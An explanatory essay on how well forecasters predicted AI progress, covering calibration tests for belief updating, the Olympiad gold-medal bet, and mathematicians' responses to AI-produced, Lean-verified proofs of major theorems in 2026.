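Forecasters also underestimated AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures time horizons on software tasks. When LEAP's spring round opened on 20 April 2026, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, while the round was still open, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

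In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI and sits on LEAP's panel, reviewed his own and other people's forecasts. In August 2025 he had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel's. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For three of his five formal forecasts, the result was within his range or on course to be. For the other two, it was far above his range.

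He gives two reasons why he was too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and since nobody could tell whether that would last, he placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of progress in percentage points. Suppose a score doubles each year, from 5% to 10% to 20% to 40%. A forecaster who adds last year's gain to this year's score expects 15% when the result is 20%, and then 30% when the result is 40%. She raises her forecast each time, but it is still too low. The doubling has to stop as the score nears 100%, and the same method would then make her forecasts too high.

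Todd's review has limits. He argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, and he grades forecasts on measures that people with that view tend to watch, such as test scores and revenue. He also reports that he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

### Who came closest

Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, it was wise to expect it in six to eighteen. The 2022 tournament supports the first part of his ranking. LEAP also supported it until the end of 2025, because its experts tended to expect more progress than its superforecasters wherever the two groups differed.

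By the spring of 2026, superforecasters, who are selected for accuracy on general questions, had gone from expecting slower AI progress than the experts to expecting faster progress. They gave even odds that an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028. The corresponding dates were 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The superforecasters' date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts', and they had also revised their views on AI's effect on society more than the experts had. They seem to have responded more strongly to the same news, but this evidence comes from one round of one panel, and they may have revised more simply because their earlier forecasts were further off.

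Company leaders' forecasts are hard to grade because few leaders state what would count as being wrong. According to Wladawsky-Berger, they have predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades well-known predictions once their date has passed. By September 2026 it had graded five, four of them as wrong. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would soon write 90% of code. The fourth came from an academic, Geoffrey Hinton, who had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists.

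Todd's ranking and the ledger disagree less than they seem to. The ledger collects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and scores a forecast that comes true a year late the same as one that never does. Amodei's forecast is arguably of the first kind, and Hinton's, from 2016, looks more like the second. Todd measures how late a forecast was, so one that was too early can still rank well. But someone deciding how many radiologists to train is harmed as much by a prediction that is ten years early as by one that is ten years late.

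### Expecting too much

The clearest case of overestimation comes from a field trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it.

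The programmers did not notice the slowdown, and estimated afterward that AI had saved them 20% of their time. When METR asked researchers to predict the result, those in economics expected savings of 39% and those in machine learning 38%. Even programmers who use a tool every day don't get the quick feedback that keeps weather forecasters calibrated, because they never see how long the same task would have taken without it. The study got that comparison from random assignment.

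METR's first trial had only sixteen programmers, who were not typical because they worked on software they already knew very well, and they used the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though both estimates were uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to do tasks without AI and some withheld the tasks on which they thought it would help most. The first group's forecast that AI would make them 24% faster was badly wrong at the time, but may have been roughly right for the same people less than a year later.

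Other forecasts were too early by a similar margin. *AI 2027* is a scenario of very rapid progress. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. The forecasters whom Epoch AI reviewed overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and thought the share of Americans whose biggest worry is technology would become about three times as large as it did. Todd forecast that the leading AI companies would have a combined yearly revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026. In July it was about $100 billion, and he expects his forecast to prove too high.

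## How to tell slow updating from bad luck

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it, but a run of misses alone doesn't show that anyone updated badly. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of ten AI milestones a 10% chance. If the milestones are independent, there is a 7% chance that three or more of them happen. If they all depend entirely on one thing, such as whether language models keep improving as they grow, there is a 10% chance that all ten happen, and one piece of bad luck would look like ten mistakes.

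She might also have started from poor probabilities and revised them well. To test her updating, we therefore have to look at how her probabilities changed. Two tests do this without anyone having to decide how far a given result should have changed them.

### Revisions that someone could have foreseen

A rational forecaster's probability for a fixed event equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later:

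probability now = expected probability later

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expected that average to be higher, she would already have a reason to raise her number. She can still predict which way she will probably update, though people often claim that she can't. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be frighteningly capable. If it is, she will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it is not, at 10%. Her probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. She will probably revise upwards by 8 points, but there is a one in five chance that she will revise downwards by 32, so her expected change is zero.

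The rule also limits how likely a person should think a large rise in her own probability is. Suppose she gives a claim probability p and sees a chance q that this will grow x-fold. The average of her possible later probabilities is then at least q × x × p. Under the rule, that average cannot exceed p, so q cannot exceed 1/x. For example, someone who gives a claim 1% should think it at most 10% likely that she will ever give it 10%.

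Carlsmith thinks people fail this test. Many of those who grew much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4 had seen the trend and could have expected a model about that good. He blames a gap between what people accept in the abstract and what they feel once they see it, and he includes himself. In a 2021 report he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced system would exist by then, which implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems arrived. On reflection he expected that he would be much more frightened than that if they did, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

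This is one person's account of himself and his impression of others, and Carlsmith offers some innocent explanations. A person may gather evidence without keeping track of it, or may be able to hold only part of it in mind at a time. Carlsmith also warns against keeping an estimate low to look consistent: "Best to just say oops, and to try to be righter." A forecaster who jumps from 5% to 30% on news she expected has made a mistake, but the mistake may well be the original 5% rather than the jump.

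Someone can revise upwards many times in a row without making a mistake. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance each year that AI progress will stall for good, and that human-level machines will arrive in five years if it never does. Her probability that they will arrive starts at 33%, and each year without a stall raises it, to 41%, 51%, 64%, 80% and finally 100%. About one time in three, she will revise upwards five times in a row. Each revision is rational, because a stall that year would have taken her probability to zero.

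A pattern across many questions is better evidence of slow updating than a single question. A slow forecaster takes in part of the news now and the rest later, so her revisions tend to continue in the same direction. *Is Metaculus slow to update* looked for this pattern on Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts. On questions with few forecasts, changes tended to reverse, as noise does. Changes on the busiest questions persisted slightly, with a correlation of about 0.1, estimated by eye. At that level, a rise of ten points would be followed, on average, by one more point. Some of this small lag may come from forecasters who had not returned to the site, rather than from anyone misreading the news.

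### Why a median year behaves differently

The best-known survey results are median years, the years by which a milestone has a 50% chance of having happened. The rule that forecasts shouldn't drift in a foreseeable direction applies to probabilities, such as the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, but not to median years.

A forecaster's median date for AGI can move later just because time passes. If she sees a 5% chance of AGI in each coming year, her median is always about thirteen and a half years away, so after four years without AGI it is predictably four years later. Her probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date, fourteen years from the start, does not change on average. It begins at 51% and falls to 40% after four years without AGI, but this is balanced by the 19% chance that AGI would arrive in those years and raise it to 100%.

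Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a model that treats every year as one attempt at building AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success. Each failed attempt lowers the estimate of that chance, so the median forecast date for AGI moves back by more than a year every year.

A forecaster can update without changing their median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2029 in early 2022, 2027 in December 2022 and still 2027 in January 2025. If he had learned nothing between those last two dates except that AGI had not arrived, he would have had to move his median later.

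Medians can also shift predictably when no time passes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI comes in 2035 and a 40% chance that it comes in 2080. Her median is 2035. If she finds out tomorrow which year is right, her median will either stay the same or move 45 years later, so she should expect it to move 18 years later on average. The expected change in her average year, 2053, is zero, but nobody can calculate an average year if there is some chance that AGI never comes.

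The thirteen-year shift between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys therefore can't be graded as it stands. The forecast curves behind it give a probability for every fixed year, but different people answered each survey.

### How much a probability should move

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, an early version of a paper that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2021, turned the rule into a test of whether people change their minds too much or too little. They define two quantities for a probability p that someone revises over time:

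movement = sum of the squared changes in p

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Their result is that, for a rational forecaster,

expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

They illustrate it with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and keeps track of the chance of two heads.

| Tosses | Probability of two heads over time | Movement |
|---|---|---|
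| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16. The uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16, and ends at zero.

The proof takes one line of algebra. When a forecaster goes from p to q, her movement minus her fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). The rule against drift makes p − q average zero, so the whole expression does too. Movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty when probabilities tend to slide back towards 50%, and is smaller when they tend to move further away from it. In Augenblick and Rabin's models, overreacting to news or giving too little weight to earlier beliefs produces an excess, while underreacting or clinging to earlier beliefs produces a shortfall.

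Because movement is the sum of the squared changes, it is much smaller for gradual revision than for a jump. A forecaster who goes from 20% to 100% in one step has a movement of 0.64, while one who gets there in eight steps of ten points has a movement of 0.08. Uncertainty falls by 0.16 in both cases. A rational forecaster will sometimes jump and sometimes move gradually, but one who moves gradually towards the answer on question after question is underreacting.

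A single forecast that creeps in one direction doesn't prove that the forecaster updates too slowly. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one makes his victory slightly more likely, so someone who updates correctly throughout a successful campaign will raise their forecast in small steps.

They applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The movement in the volunteers' forecasts was 20% greater than the fall in their uncertainty. Excess movement was also a personal trait, since those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better. Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong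 ones. The excess fits this finding, because political news mostly comes in small pieces. The finding would also predict too little movement after rare, strong results, which is the more worrying error for AI.

The movement test can miss slow updating. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a forecaster who ignores a piece of evidence still passes, because her probabilities are right for someone who never saw it. An AI researcher who stopped reading about language models in 2022 could pass in 2026. To detect this, one would have to check whether news that was already public when she made each forecast predicts her next revision.

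### The Olympiad gold medal

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. According to the announcement, as relayed in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no internet or other tools, and proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

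The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had given the outcome a 2.3% chance in advance, and the domain experts 8.6%.

The other forecast was a bet, with no money at stake, between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from early 2022, Christiano gave a less than 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before that year's contest and work within its time limits. Silver and bronze did not count, and he thought those much more likely. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", but about a slightly different claim, that the ability would exist by the end of 2025. He also refused to forecast whether anyone would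 release such a system as open source, a requirement of a public challenge on the same subject.

The difference between the two claims could have mattered. A copy of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* includes a note from Christiano asking that his own, more precise wording be used to decide the result. The market resolved to yes, and according to a comment on his post, he confirmed it.

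| Forecaster | Chance given to gold | Movement when it happened | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.022 |
| Tournament's experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.079 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 0.074 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 0.134 |

The superforecasters moved about 42 times as much as their uncertainty fell. For a single jump from probability p to 100%, this ratio is always (1 − p)/p, the odds they had given against the event, so it shows only that something they thought very unlikely happened. If AI had failed, their movement would have been about 0.0005, far below the fall in uncertainty, and nobody would have accused them of updating too slowly.

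Augenblick and Rabin note that if all we observe of someone's beliefs is a jump from 5% to 100%, we can reject, at the usual 5% significance level, the hypothesis that she is rational. The superforecasters fail that test. But the Olympiad was one of 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025, and people single it out because the result was so surprising. If the 38 questions had been independent and each had a true 2.3% chance of a surprising outcome, the chance of at least one such surprise would have been 59%.

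The medal is more useful for comparing forecasters with each other. The experts gave it a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, a ratio of about 3.7. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now put about 79% of her trust in the experts and 21% in the superforecasters, at least on questions like this one. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the shift shouldn't extend to unrelated topics such as hydrogen prices. It also doesn't show that 8.6% was a good forecast, since someone who had said 40% would gain trust relative to both groups.

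In the bet, Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky 67% and Christiano 33%. Christiano called this "1 bit of epistemic credit", since one bit is a doubling of the odds. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. The unequal stakes are fair because, on Christiano's figures, Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's would double 8% of the time and shrink by about 9% the rest of the time, which averages out to no change.

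Christiano later withdrew his suggestion that readers double their relative trust in Yudkowsky. He wrote that neither man had thought about the question for long and that it would be reasonable not to update much. The bet compared a few hours' guesswork about school mathematics problems, while readers wanted to know whose general picture of AI was right. The size of Yudkowsky's win is also unclear, because he gave his probability as "at least" a certain figure. If his real number was 30%, the ratio of his probability to Christiano's was 3.75, but Christiano had said he would give more credit only if Yudkowsky raised his forecast in advance.

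### Why the AI record is hard to test

The Olympiad result would be stronger evidence if it came with other, independent surprises. The experts also beat the superforecasters on the tournament's three AI benchmarks, but the four results were not independent. If they had been, multiplying their likelihood ratios (3.7 for the medal and 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2 for the benchmarks) would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, or 98% of the trust. If a single unknown fact about language models determined all four, together they are worth little more than the strongest one, which alone gives the experts 79%. The right figure lies somewhere between the two.

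The choice of questions also biases the record. Forecasters in the tournament predicted the year in which an AI would win Olympiad gold. Such a question resolves early only if the event happens early, so the first questions to resolve tend to be those on which progress was fast. Forecasters will therefore look too pessimistic unless graders also count each year that passes without the event as a correct "not yet". Question writers also prefer striking milestones, which most forecasters think unlikely.

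Larger sets of questions give a less dramatic picture. A 2021 review, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, collected all 259 AI questions on the site and used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, to exclude late forecasts made when the answer was obvious. It found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected *too much* progress. This result predates ChatGPT, and it suggests that the later underestimates were not a long-standing habit of all AI forecasters. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) analyses 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Only 69 had clear answers by June 2023, so even questions written in advance can take years to resolve.

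Stale answers are another problem because they hide how quickly people reacted, which is the question in dispute. The tournament ended in 2022, so its record shows the superforecasters going straight from 2.3% to 100%, though many of them must have changed their minds along the way. In July 2024, for example, an AI from Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard. If that had taken them to 40%, their movement would have been 0.50 instead of 0.95. The missing answers don't bias the movement test, because the equality between movement and the fall in uncertainty holds for any dates fixed in advance.

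Benchmarks also have a maximum score, which limits how far a forecast can be too high. If AI's score on a test rises from 10% to 95%, a forecast of no change is 85 points too low, but even a forecast of 100% is only five points too high. A record made up of tests that AI has nearly mastered will therefore show large errors on the low side, however careful the forecasters were. Organisers replace a test once AI scores near the maximum, so the series of forecasts on it ends after two or three rounds.

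### What data would settle it

The evidence would have to be dated probabilities that the same people gave for fixed events several times before the answers were known. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is that the test needs a total movement of at least 3. For questions followed to their answers, the expected total is the sum of p(1 − p) at the start. Reaching 3 would take 12 independent questions that start at 50%, 34 that start at 10%, or 134 that start at 2.3%. There may not be that many independent events in AI alone, so the questions would have to cover robots, drug approvals, company revenues and employment as well as test scores. They should include outcomes that would count against the optimists' views, and someone would have to write them before knowing which would turn out to be interesting.

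The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel comes closest, because 264 of its experts and superforecasters have twice given probabilities for each level of AI's importance by 2040. We can apply the movement test to this kind of question by adding up the movement for each level, without waiting until 2040 for the answer. But the 264 people were reacting to the same nine months of news on one question, so their forecasts are closer to one observation than to 264. The panel would need to repeat dozens of questions several times each.

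Comparing forecasts with simple trend lines would help to identify people who ignore evidence. If the trend in a published score on the day of a forecast regularly predicts how the forecaster will revise that forecast three months later, she was slow to update, and bad luck can't explain the pattern.

Forecasters could also write down beforehand how much a result would change their forecasts. Christiano, for example, said that an Olympiad gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, from 25% to perhaps 40%. Given his 8% chance of gold, the rule against drift implies that he should have expected to fall to about 24% without it. With a few dozen such commitments, anyone could compare a forecaster's revisions with her plans. An unlucky forecaster would be surprised often but revise as much as she had planned,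 while a slow one would revise less.

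## How mathematicians responded to AI proofs

People can usually dispute what an AI result means, which makes it hard to tell slow updating from reasonable doubt. This is much less of a problem in mathematics, because once a computer has checked every step of a proof, there is little room to argue about whether the theorem is true. Several groups had also predicted in writing when AI would produce such proofs.

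### What forecasters expected

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous problems, known as the Millennium Prize problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. The median respondent to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve an open problem of this kind in about 2054.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts. Linear interpolation between the 2030 and 2040 figures puts the chance at 50% in the late 2030s, more than fifteen years earlier than the other survey's forecast. Some of that gap comes from the wording, since LEAP also counted proofs by people with AI's help.

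Panellists with high forecasts pointed to the Olympiad gold medals of that summer and to rising FrontierMath scores. They thought mathematics suited AI because its answers can be checked. Many cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were a year or 18 months from solving one of the seven Millennium problems. Those with low forecasts replied that a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. AI was solving fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. Many also doubted that the current kind of AI could invent new concepts.

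Part of the pessimism came from the prize rules rather than doubts about AI. The rules require at least two years between publication and award, which many low forecasters thought almost ruled out an award by 2027 or 2030. Someone who expected the mathematics to be finished in 2026 could still have answered 5%. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

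Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the breakthroughs, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis are available from much closer to the event. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Metaculus forecasters expected a resolution in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and in about 2035 just before the proof appeared in November. He adds that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. Claude did no better when Peter Wildeford asked it about a 40-day window. It gave a proof a 0.05% chance and called any estimate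 above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

### The proofs of 2026

The first AI proofs of the year gave mathematicians little reason to revise those dates. In January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved several of the many open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), mathematicians generally considered these problems relatively easy, and one had already appeared in China's selection test for the 2012 Mathematical Olympiad.

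In May an internal OpenAI model settled a much better problem. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that, for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs eventually stays below

n^(1 + ε)

The model found arrangements that beat this bound for one particular ε. The simplified proof mathematicians later wrote has an ε of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive value refutes the conjecture.

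In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explained the proof and recorded their reactions to it. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, had put the conjecture in a "top 10" list in April to show that not all of the problems were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within a month.

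Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at the Collège de France and Cambridge, at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening "adjusting [his] world view". The next morning he learned that it had found a counterexample, and was relieved. He could imagine a machine reaching a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. Even so, he bet that progress was not about to level off and that AI would soon solve many problems in ways that would be hard to explain away.

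In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had produced a new related result while trying. On 4 September the company announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the proof has 13 million lines and was written in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who had been writing his own Lean proof of the theorem, conceded the same day in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena.

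Four days later OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, together with a Lean proof. The solution showed that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. On 6 October the company released 722 papers at once, and on 20 November Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean.

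### What Lean checks

In Lean, every definition and every step of a proof has to be explicit, and a core program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. An accepted proof can still mislead. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard sets out four questions to ask about AI-written code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them for Alpöge's proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.)

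| Question | What can go wrong | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement say what mathematicians mean? | A version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ | It uses the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Large proofs overwhelm ordinary computers | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output |
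| Does the code prove that statement? | The code can quietly change a definition | Two separate tools found an exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean itself can have a bug, and has had one | Several checkers accepted it, and two of them come with proofs that they cannot accept a false one |

Lean can't determine by itself whether a formal statement matches what people meant. This was easy to check for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained its statement. In October the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. He also discusses the 290 Lean files in OpenAI's October release. About 38 of them don't state the main theorem of the paper they accompany, though OpenAI never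 said they did.

Machine checking matters because it can have a very large likelihood ratio, meaning that correct proofs are far more likely to pass than wrong ones. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year. Almost all of them are wrong. Suppose one claim in 1,000 is right. A referee who passes every correct proof and 5% of wrong ones has a likelihood ratio of 20, so her approval raises the chance that a proof is right to only about 2%. Raising it to 99% takes a ratio of about 100,000. Several independently written programs that check every step could plausibly reach that ratio, though no single reader of a long proof could.

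The method also exposed a bad claim the same week. Alessandro Masullo had hurriedly posted a 940-page proof of his own, which he admitted was far from ready. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found that 293 statements were false as printed and that the whole proof depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

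### Accepting the theorem

Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually need months to check a proof of this importance, but the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in this one on 21 November, a day after its release. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, finished his own check the same day and describes it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors.

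Mathematicians gave machine checks much less weight a few years earlier. Quanta Magazine (2021) describes how Johan Commelin, a Lean expert, hesitated in 2020 before checking a theorem by Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist. He feared that colleagues would be unimpressed because they already trusted Scholze, although Scholze himself wasn't entirely sure of the proof. The 2026 proof had passed a machine check before any human read it, and that check was the main reason to believe it.

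Accepting the Riemann hypothesis was also easy for mathematicians, because nearly all of them already believed it and hundreds of published results assume it. Erdős's conjecture is a better test of whether evidence changes people's minds. Gowers says that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it, and that most people shared his confidence. Noga Alon had heard Erdős lecture on the problem many times. Both changed their minds as soon as they had a counterexample, and so did their seven co-authors.

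### Revising expectations

It is much less clear how far mathematicians have revised their views of AI. Two days after OpenAI's October release, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) began collecting short responses. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in his field on the list of solved problems. He had expected this about a year later, and he noticed that some people still claimed the problems solved in their own fields were not so important. In his November introduction to Taylor's guest post, *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Buzzard said that in 2024 he would probably not have believed a description of 2026.

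These reactions come from people who chose to write in the days when they were most surprised. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions about their careers, their use of AI and the health of the field, but the survey came before the Riemann proof. Nobody seems to have asked the same mathematicians for probabilities before and after the proof.

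How much mathematicians should have revised their views depends on how often AI fails, which a list of successes doesn't show. Henry Wilton, in the October collection, complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how it chose its problems or how many attempts had failed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports failures as well as successes, in a test on 68 open Erdős problems chosen in advance by the organisers, with a budget of $300 for each and a formal check of every solution. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. At Astra's rate, a solution costs about $10,000, which is cheap for a result that would merit a paper in a leading journal.

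*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) asserts that AI can now solve a well-defined research problem 90% of the time. It also tabulates a set of 49 open problems, of which AI alone had solved five by the autumn and people working with AI another five:

| Importance of the problem | Solved | Posed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 | 27% |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 | 11% |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 | 17% |
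| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 | 33% |

The numbers are tiny, but the success rate is not obviously lower for more important problems. If that holds up, AI solving a famous problem doesn't mean that it can now do everything mathematicians consider easier. The 90% figure and the 3% figure can both be about right, because people have already tried and failed to solve the open problems.

The clearest revision on record is in a market's odds that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Mowshowitz relays a report from Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance and software, that the odds had gone from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low. He also thought that 16% for a verified answer within 37 days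 was too high, and that the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were still too low.

The market's move from 5% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 19. If the Riemann proof had a 30% chance of appearing by late November given that someone settles P versus NP before 2028, it must have had only a 1.6% chance given that no one does. That is hard to defend, because AI had already proved a weaker form of the hypothesis in October. But if the right price beforehand was 20%, a ratio of four is enough to reach 50%, and much of the jump was traders catching up with news they had ignored. A commenter on the September posts of Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, made a similar complaint after the Navier–Stokes solution, asking why its writers still did not expect P versus NP to be settled soon.

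Prices are also a poor guide to what mathematicians think, since anyone can trade. Experiments by Augenblick and colleagues suggest that forecasters would move too little after such a strong signal, and Metaculus's dates seem to fit that pattern. Its forecasters had moved their dates by only about ten years when the August and October results were already public.

### What a proof is for

Some critics say that the 17 million lines of code Alpöge released, which nobody has read through, are not a proof in the sense that matters. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof is special because readers can in principle go through it themselves, so they can believe the theorem without taking anybody's word for it. For that, a proof has to be intelligible, and mathematicians have to be able to share its ideas.

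The argument is weaker on certainty than on explanation. De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians rely on colleagues outside their own specialism. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the Lean check, so they can trust a few short programs instead of experts. But the check doesn't explain the result, and Buzzard told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

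Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, thinks that in much of the commentary on AI, people move the standard once AI has met the old one. He recalls that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have named AI solving Millennium problems as the moment to panic. He has no patience with people who now say that of course AI can do it, and name some further feat that would impress them.

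Mathematicians wanted proofs they could understand long before AI began producing proofs. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, many mathematicians were unhappy. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, wrote in 1994 that these mathematicians had not really doubted the theorem but wanted a proof that people could understand. In September 2026, before the October release and the Riemann proof, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that solving major problems is only a proxy for understanding. They also accepted that AI could solve such problems, so they were not using the demand for understanding to avoid admitting what AI could do.

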